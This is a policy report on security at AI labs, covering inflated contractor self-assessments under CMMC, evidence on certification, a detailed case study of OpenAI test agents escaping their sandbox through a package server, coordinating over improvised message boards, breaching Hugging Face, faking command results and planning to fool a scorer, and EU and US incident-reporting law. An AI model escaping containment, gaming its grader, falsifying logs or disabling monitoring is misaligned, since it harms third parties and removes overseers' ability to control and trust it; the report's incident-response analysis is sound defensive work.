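Contractors' scores for their own security can differ widely from an outsider's. In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on the Pentagon's scale, which runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, after a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Some inflated scores are surely honest errors, but an independent assessor would catch those as well as deliberate ones.

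The first version of CMMC, from 2020, had five levels. The Pentagon cut them to three after contractors complained about the cost and complexity.

| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
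| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 plus 24 aimed at advanced, persistent attackers | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, companies must also confirm every year that they still comply. RAND includes the Level 3 safeguards in its SL3 for AI labs, so they are relevant outside defence too.

### The 2026 suspension

Self-assessments became a contract condition on 10 November 2025. The second phase, which would have required outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts, was due a year later. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended it and set up a task force to review the whole programme. The suspension also covers the government's Level 3 assessments, as Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026) points out. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

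Officials blamed the cost to small firms. GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes a department estimate of about $150,000 per contractor for Level 2. SecurityWeek reports that officials also cited a shortage of assessors. *What the CMMC Phase II Pause Means for Your Compliance Program*, from the security vendor RADICL, repeats figures from a town-hall meeting that support this claim. Only 1,866 companies had passed, out of an estimated 118,000 to 180,000 that would need to. There were 1,082 certified assessors and 637 lead assessors, and each assessment takes three people. Even if those counts do not overlap, there are enough assessors for at most 573 teams. To assess 118,000 companies every three years, each team would have to finish about 69 assessments a year, or more than one a week.

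GAO had warned in March that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage of private assessors. Outside assessments of AI labs and their suppliers could face a similar shortage, although a scheme for a dozen labs would need far fewer people with much rarer skills.

For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and some government-led assessments, an arrangement close to the one that failed its audits. The False Claims Act is still a deterrent, because a company that misreports its compliance can be sued, but only if someone discovers the false report. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the pause may even increase the risk of being sued.

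The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the pause in September by saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, the department had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of pausing for reform. Davies wants continuous checks instead of a snapshot every three years. Her criticism of CMMC is fair, but a company's own report is also a snapshot, and it lacks independent assessment.

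The task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but outside assessments remained on hold. Rishikof argued in *Rulemaking by Memo* (2026) that the suspension might not survive in court because the Pentagon imposed it by memo. A Florida assessment firm sued on similar grounds in December (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

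CMMC provides good evidence that self-reports are unreliable, but almost none that outside assessment reduces breaches. The 1,866 companies that passed early would be a poor test because they chose to get certified before it was required.

### Studies that could separate the two effects

A randomised trial would be the best way to measure whether certification reduces breaches. The government could offer free certification to a random half of the small firms that apply for it and follow both halves. Since all of the firms would have applied and the offers would be random, the two groups should be equally careful on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the claim rate from 2% to 1%, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 firms in each group for a year. That seems feasible for a scheme with tens of thousands of users.

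Without a trial, researchers can study firms that got certified for reasons unrelated to their own caution. When a government or a large customer starts requiring a certificate, researchers can compare the change in incidents at the affected suppliers with the change at similar, unaffected suppliers over the same period. The wealth manager's network would have suited this method well if the company had given half the partners an extra year before the requirement applied to them.

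The CMMC suspension may allow another comparison, between contractors that passed an assessment shortly before July 2026 and contractors that cancelled one booked for the autumn. Both groups were willing to be assessed, so they should be more alike than certified and uncertified firms in general. Contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon, so some of the outcome data exists. But the groups may be too small, and the firms that cancelled may be the ones that expected to fail.

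Studies using any of these designs must count incidents carefully, because a company with good monitoring notices more break-ins than a careless one. A certificate that improves monitoring could therefore appear to increase breaches. This bias affects insurance claims and public leaks less than it affects incidents that companies detect and report themselves.

### Peer-reviewed studies

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly measured business results rather than breaches. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no significant benefit. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that certified companies listed in the United States improved on some measures, including profitability. That improvement is weak evidence of better security, because a certificate can raise profits by winning customers who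 require one. A solid peer-reviewed estimate of certification's effect on breaches is hard to find.

American hospitals provide better data on breaches because they must disclose large ones by law. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that health-care organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) found that buying more security technology did not by itself reduce hospital breaches. The effect depended on whether a hospital had built the technology into its daily work or adopted it largely for show.

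These studies concern spending and technology rather than certificates, and hospitals are very different from AI labs. Still, the pattern probably carries over, because it depends more on how organisations respond to pressure than on what they do. This is a reason for caution about making certificates compulsory. Firms that volunteer tend to take the work seriously, while firms that only need the certificate may look for the quickest way to get it. Delve allegedly met that demand.

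### From common attacks to states

Suppose a thousand firms suffer 1,000 breaches in a year, 999 by ordinary criminals and one by a foreign intelligence service. If certification prevents 900 of the criminal breaches but not the intelligence service's, total breaches fall by 90%. That figure would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a lab that relied on it to keep out a state. Insurance data makes this problem worse because a company whose files a spy has quietly copied has nothing to claim for, so the theft doesn't appear in the data.

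Criminals who use public tools usually move on to an easier target when an attack fails, so a firm benefits from being somewhat better protected than other firms. A state that wants a particular lab's model weights will keep trying by other routes, and Cyber Essentials was never meant to stop it. Level 3 of CMMC was written to counter such attackers, but it has no public record of results, and its assessments are suspended.

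Cyber Essentials Plus could still be worthwhile for a lab's smaller suppliers, since criminals with ordinary tools can steal the lab's data from them too. It would not have stopped the poisoned update that reached Mercor. A short wait before installing updates would have stopped it, and the scheme's 14-day deadline for security fixes allows such a wait.

As with RAND's levels, there are too few labs to measure the effect of a certificate statistically. If a lab has a 10% chance of a serious theft each year and certification halves it, researchers would need about 430 years of operation from certified labs, and as many from uncertified ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six labs of each kind, that would take 72 years, even if every theft became known. Labs will have to learn whether their controls work by attacking them and studying incidents.

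## Responding to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best publicly documented security failure at an AI lab was caused by the lab's own models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another week to work out that its agents were the intruders.

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), arranges the work under the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, such as deciding who may shut a system down. Detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself, including analysing it, warning other people and making repairs. The organisation then uses the lessons to improve its preparation. The guide leaves detailed steps to playbooks, which are written instructions for particular kinds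 of incident, such as ransomware.

OpenAI had prepared for incidents, at least in writing. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has sections on detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them outside the company.

### Two months of warnings

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran. Agents in training and testing gradually turned this server into a shared message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the main events in UTC.

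| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the server and told JFrog about the flaw |
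| 7–8 July | Got back online and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off |
| 16–17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems between 13 and 19 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and responders began stopping the test |
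| 20–21 July | Lost their access | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before the tests restarted on 7 July, and the best was probably the alert of 27 June. Responders correctly traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. The evidence may not have alarmed them because hacking is normal in a hacking test.

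On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server. They saved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the known holes. Colleagues had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders of the response did not grasp its significance. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have" done so.

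### How Hugging Face noticed first

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal credentials, which they used to spread through its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

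Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing its credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The break-in happened over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the response could have been even faster.

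| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the break-in | About two days at most, from the first theft of server credentials | Nine days from the same point |
| Containing it | Cut off access on 13 July | Began stopping the test 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert of 19 July |
| Telling the public | Three days after cutting off access | One day after making the connection |
| Publishing a detailed account | 13 days after its first announcement | 36 days after its first announcement |

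In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but it learned about the link to Hugging Face partly by luck. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two because of the attack. Willison also noted this detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

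Disclosure was the fastest part of OpenAI's response. The company disclosed the incident without spending weeks confirming the details, and it later had to correct some of them. For example, on 21 July it described the main model as "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never meant to release the model.

### Ten days to stop the model

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over a machine that ran the package server. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages.

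Shutting down the model took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it. It then found one more checkpoint from the family and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Staff evidently lacked a complete list of where copies were running. Such a list also matters for preventing theft, since a lab can't protect copies of its weights that it has lost track of.

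### What the investigators could see

OpenAI asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, study the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

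OpenAI first said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but the investigation found a different main motive. Agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes within hours of starting the message board. Their logs showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

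METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the investigation's scope, which excluded the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July and the quality of the company's response. The public account of that response therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own report, which METR did not check.

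Some details are still missing from the public record:

- which OpenAI team saw the problem in late May, and whom it told
- the name of "Organization 1", a service on which agents used a customer's account to store stolen credentials and attack code
- the "few accounts" on other services that models accessed during unrelated tests
- part of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which it redacted as intellectual property
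- the exact prompt, an omission that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out

METR partly fills the last gap by reporting that the instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that other methods would fail.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its work with advanced models and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to an August report, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026). It removed the package server from the affected research environment and began isolating risky work more strictly. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This monitoring already covered many training runs in July, but not the tests involved in the incident.

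The most concrete new rule sets a deadline for pausing an activity. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause one hour after the alert would have stopped the agents at about 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43. This assumes the rule would have covered that alert, which came from a network tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor.

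Software can still do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting them. OpenAI is working on tools to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. The rule also might not have helped on 27 June, when responders had an innocent-looking explanation for what they saw and could have dismissed the alert as a false alarm.

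OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested its own monitors retrospectively, and it also used what it learned from the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A better test would use a kind of escape that the monitors' designers had not seen.

The August report also promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These rules would address the failures of May and June more directly than better detection would, because people had already seen the behaviour. At the time of the report, OpenAI was still writing much of this protocol.

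OpenAI's disclosure policy came after another incident, in which agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as saying that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. The incident was not clearly a security breach or serious harm, the categories for which an EU code sets reporting deadlines. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, and described six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

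### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27.

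The state wants court orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, as well as the return of any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A thousand violations by each would cost $5 million in total, so the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines, unless the court counted a separate violation for every user misled.

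In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He calls OpenAI's response "extensive and transparent" and points to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

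The claim that the attack was foreseeable looks fairly strong, based on OpenAI's own timeline. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had found an unknown flaw in the package server and taken the server over. Two days later, OpenAI gave agents access to a rebuilt version. Nobody at the company could have predicted the exact flaws that agents would find in July, and whether the attack meets the legal test for foreseeability is for the court to decide.

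The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is harder to judge without knowing what counted as losing control, which could cover anything from an agent reading one forbidden web page to an agent taking over a server. OpenAI could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing a short description of each incident.

Boone reports that the lawsuit cites two more disclosures by OpenAI. In October, the company said it had found that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both findings weaken the case for the 30-minute rule, because a pause that depends on an alert fails if an agent can block the alert.

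### Anthropic and Meta

Other labs have had similar failures. The magazine that published Maundrill's article also reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. By 6 August, it was reporting that Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed an AI exploit incident. METR adds that agents from other companies have reportedly also used improvised message boards.

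These disclosures support Pusateri's point that the problem is common, but they don't show that OpenAI handled it as well as the others did. Victim counts are a poor way to compare labs, since careful labs find more incidents. It would be more useful to compare how long after an agent's first outside access each lab discovered it, warned the victim and made a public statement. OpenAI looks bad by these measures partly because it published enough timestamps for outsiders to calculate them.

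Anthropic found out that contractors had misused its models and cut them off within 90 minutes, while OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping its agents. The comparison is rough, because cancelling a leaked key is much easier than stopping hundreds of agents on shared machines. More worryingly, someone outside the lab noticed the problem first in both cases.

### When the intruder is the lab's own model

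A playbook for this kind of incident would have to include fixing the model before anyone restarts the test. An ordinary playbook assumes that the intruder comes from outside and that closing the way in keeps them out. OpenAI closed the way in on 5 and 6 July, then let the agents back in by restarting the test. The main model had also been trained while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing their environment, so repairing the server did not remove that tendency from the model.

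**Whom to notify.** A lab whose agents have escaped has to search the agents' logs for victims, whereas a company that suffers a break-in usually knows who the victim is. The lab's victims may be the owners of leaked passwords on services it has never dealt with. OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of several other services, as well as its own board committee and the authorities. Some of these reports have legal deadlines.

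Victims also need a way to ask whether an attack came from a lab. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the intrusion. On 20 July, it told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. If it already had that name when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, asking OpenAI about it then could have saved three days. A 24-hour contact at every lab would make asking easier at little cost.

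An agent's transcript is the best evidence of what it did, and these agents were trying to falsify theirs. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained faked command results. The fakes it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator access to the cluster holding the message board before OpenAI copied the messages for investigators on 20 July. METR thinks significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

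A lab should keep logs where its agents cannot reach them, even if those agents have administrator rights. In an October post, METR argued that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure. Investigators also need tools they can trust. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran that same model. METR found mistakes in the model's analysis but no specific case of it lying.

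Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face sensibly advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident, and a lab could do the same with a model unrelated to the one under investigation.

OpenAI encrypted the main model and closed off research access to it. This kept the evidence safe but prevented METR from testing how the model behaved under other conditions. A playbook could require the lab to keep an exact copy that investigators can run on an isolated network. Deleting the weights would be a mistake, since nobody could study why the model behaved as it did.

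**When to halt a model.** Stopping a model that hundreds of researchers use is much more disruptive than stopping a single test, so labs should set the threshold before an incident. Forbidden internet access, messages between agents that should be isolated, and new administrator accounts would be reasonable grounds for an automatic pause. All three happened before 7 July. These triggers should also apply to hacking tests, with exceptions only for actions inside the agent's assigned target.

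Labs could also reduce the risk by limiting how long agents work on tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### Sharing playbooks and incident reports

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with government and industry. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners, and includes checklists of what to report. A company like Hugging Face could use it to report the server names and account details it had found. A lab would still need its own rules for deciding when to shut down a model.

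In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked incident response playbooks, coordinated and suited to the complicated supply chains behind AI systems, third for cost-effectiveness. They ranked sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions, but the events of July support them. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker on the day they compared it.

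The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. The quick release was useful to companies that run their own AI agents. But it came a month before the technical report that described how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so a second edition could offer labs much more.

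METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder. METR's proposal includes questions that the OpenAI inquiry left out, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. An investigation into a lab's response should also cover the decisions people made, since better decisions in June could have prevented the attack.

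Labs have some reason not to disclose incidents, because California is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it in court. METR wrote that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. A confidential reporting system like the one NASA runs for American pilots could partly solve this problem. Pilots who report mistakes to NASA get limited protection from penalties, which does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for labs could collect near misses like those of May and June, while leaving companies responsible for attacks on outsiders.

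## Legal duties on security and incident reporting

Several laws require labs to report certain failures, though labs have no confidential system for reporting near misses. The main laws are the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU requires companies to secure their most capable models. The three states require large labs to publish and follow a security plan, but none of these states requires a lab to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury.

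### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

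The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers security and incident reporting in detail. The Code is voluntary. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but those that don't sign have to show this some other way.

A signatory first writes a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. A March 2025 draft would have set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets the company choose the level. A lab warned about state hackers would still struggle to argue that it doesn't expect them.

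Anthropic's August risk report leaves out sophisticated insiders, but the Code, which Anthropic has signed, makes no exception for them. Anthropic may have promised more in its confidential documents for the AI Office. If it hasn't, the AI Office has reason to ask why the company leaves these insiders out.

The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

- ordinary security, such as multifactor login, email filtering and prompt software updates
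- a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, with encryption and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- hardened interfaces to the weights, for example with limits on how fast data can come out
- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights, training on insider threats, sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves out, and checks of training data for tampering
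- red-team tests, outside reviews, and a team that watches for intrusions

Much of this resembles RAND's SL2 and SL3, but without RAND's numerical limits. For example, the Code doesn't cap how many people may copy the weights. It also has few requirements for suppliers. The background checks extend to contractors, and the register should include rented data centres, but the list has no equivalent of the flow-down terms in the SL5 draft.

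Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data instead of a software one. Each signatory has to explain its security measures in a report to the AI Office, including how far they align with outside guidance such as RAND's. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

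By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, though Article 55 still applies to it.

### Three states with one template

The state laws share definitions, thresholds and structure (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

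The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". It doesn't specify those practices, so a lab could comply by honestly describing mediocre security. The law still has some force because a lab must then follow its own framework. METR describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding.

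New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires the same description "in detail". It also creates an office that can write further reporting rules, which could matter more than anything in the current text.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor sees the unredacted framework and cannot have a financial interest in the lab or be paid based on the result. The lab must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

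| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Security measures | The Act requires "adequate" protection, and the Code lists measures | The lab describes its own and must follow them | Same as California, but "in detail" | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
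| Failures to report | Serious harm and, under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches, including copying of weights | Theft of, access to or changes to weights that cause death or injury, catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, some deception by models | Same as California | Same as California |
| Report to | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
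| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

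The Illinois section on incident reports has no start date of its own. Illinois laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the reporting duty presumably begins in 2027.

The state laws require every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but almost no revenue would not face these penalties. The computing threshold also leaves a gap, because a lab that learns to train more efficiently could build a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

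### A theft with no victims

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American lab discovers that someone has copied the weights of an unreleased model. The copy was taken out through a contractor's account in February. The model is above the computing threshold, nobody has been harmed, and the lab has signed the EU Code.

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes "exfiltration" of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a lab would not have to report a theft that had not killed or injured anyone. New York and Illinois use the same words. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Read literally, these laws would not require a lab to report a theft even if it believed the thief was about to use the model to kill people.

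The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can mean more than $1 billion in property losses. A person copying the weights doesn't meet this part of the definition, even though the stolen weights might well be worth that much and the laws count intangible property. The loss has to come from the model itself helping with a weapon, committing a crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

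A lab might have to report a model that copied itself out of the lab's systems, even if it wouldn't have to report a spy's theft of the same model. The laws also require labs to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. This duty applies even if no one is injured.

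Earlier bills would have covered a spy's theft of model weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted theft of weights as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* has the text). New York State Senate records show that the version of RAISE lawmakers first passed had a similar test. California lawmakers deliberately chose narrower wording for SB 53. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the amendments included limiting certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

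The narrower definition spares labs from reporting every suspicious login, but it is too narrow for stolen weights. The government would learn of a theft only after someone had been hurt, and only if the lab could connect the injury to a model it can no longer monitor. A thief can keep a copy for months before using it, and in that time the government could act, for example by warning other labs or looking for the copy.

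An employee might tell the authorities anyway. SB 53 protects staff who handle these risks if they report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Its whistleblower chapter has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights that causes loss of property. That definition helps decide which employees are protected but doesn't add to what the lab must report.

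**The EU.** The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of incident. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, 2025). It has five days after learning of a "serious cybersecurity breach" to report it, and the Code says such breaches include the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". Our lab would therefore have until Saturday 6 March. It would then owe updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

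There are two legal doubts about this answer. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The deadlines are written for incidents that a model was involved in causing, and the lab could argue that its model was stolen but did not help cause the theft. Neither argument seems strong for a lab that has signed the Code. The Code has a set of measures for unreleased weights, and the brackets around "self-" suggest that its drafters meant to include thefts by people as well as by models.

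A company that hasn't signed has a stronger case for not reporting that a model was copied. The Act's own definition of a serious incident requires an outcome such as death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or "serious harm to property or the environment". Meta, for example, could argue that copying an unreleased model causes none of these.

A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies with shares on an American stock exchange to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The US attorney general can delay disclosure for national security reasons. The rule doesn't apply to most private companies.

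| Rule | Must the lab report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No, unless its own framework promises a report | None |
| EU Code, for a signatory | Very probably | 6 March |
| AI Act, for a company that has not signed | Probably not | None |
| US securities rule, for a listed company | Yes, if the theft is material | Four business days after deciding that it is |

New York's RAISE Act might not apply even after an injury, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and an unreleased model may never have been in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no express limit of this kind.

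If the thief used the model in June to injure someone, the lab would have 72 hours to report the incident to Illinois, and to New York if the model had a connection there. Both 72-hour periods can start once the lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day period would start when the lab discovered the incident.

### Suppliers

The thief in this example used a contractor's account, but the contractor's employer would have no duty under any of the three state laws. These laws regulate "frontier developers", meaning companies that train the models. They don't require a data-labelling firm or a cloud company hosting the weights to meet a security standard or report a break-in to the state. RAISE lets a lab argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but it doesn't allow the state to fine a supplier.

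Article 55 likewise applies to the provider of the model, but cloud and data-centre companies in the EU have duties under a separate law, the NIS2 directive. They must manage their own security risks, send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Whether the theft of a customer's model weights counts as "significant" depends on the damage.

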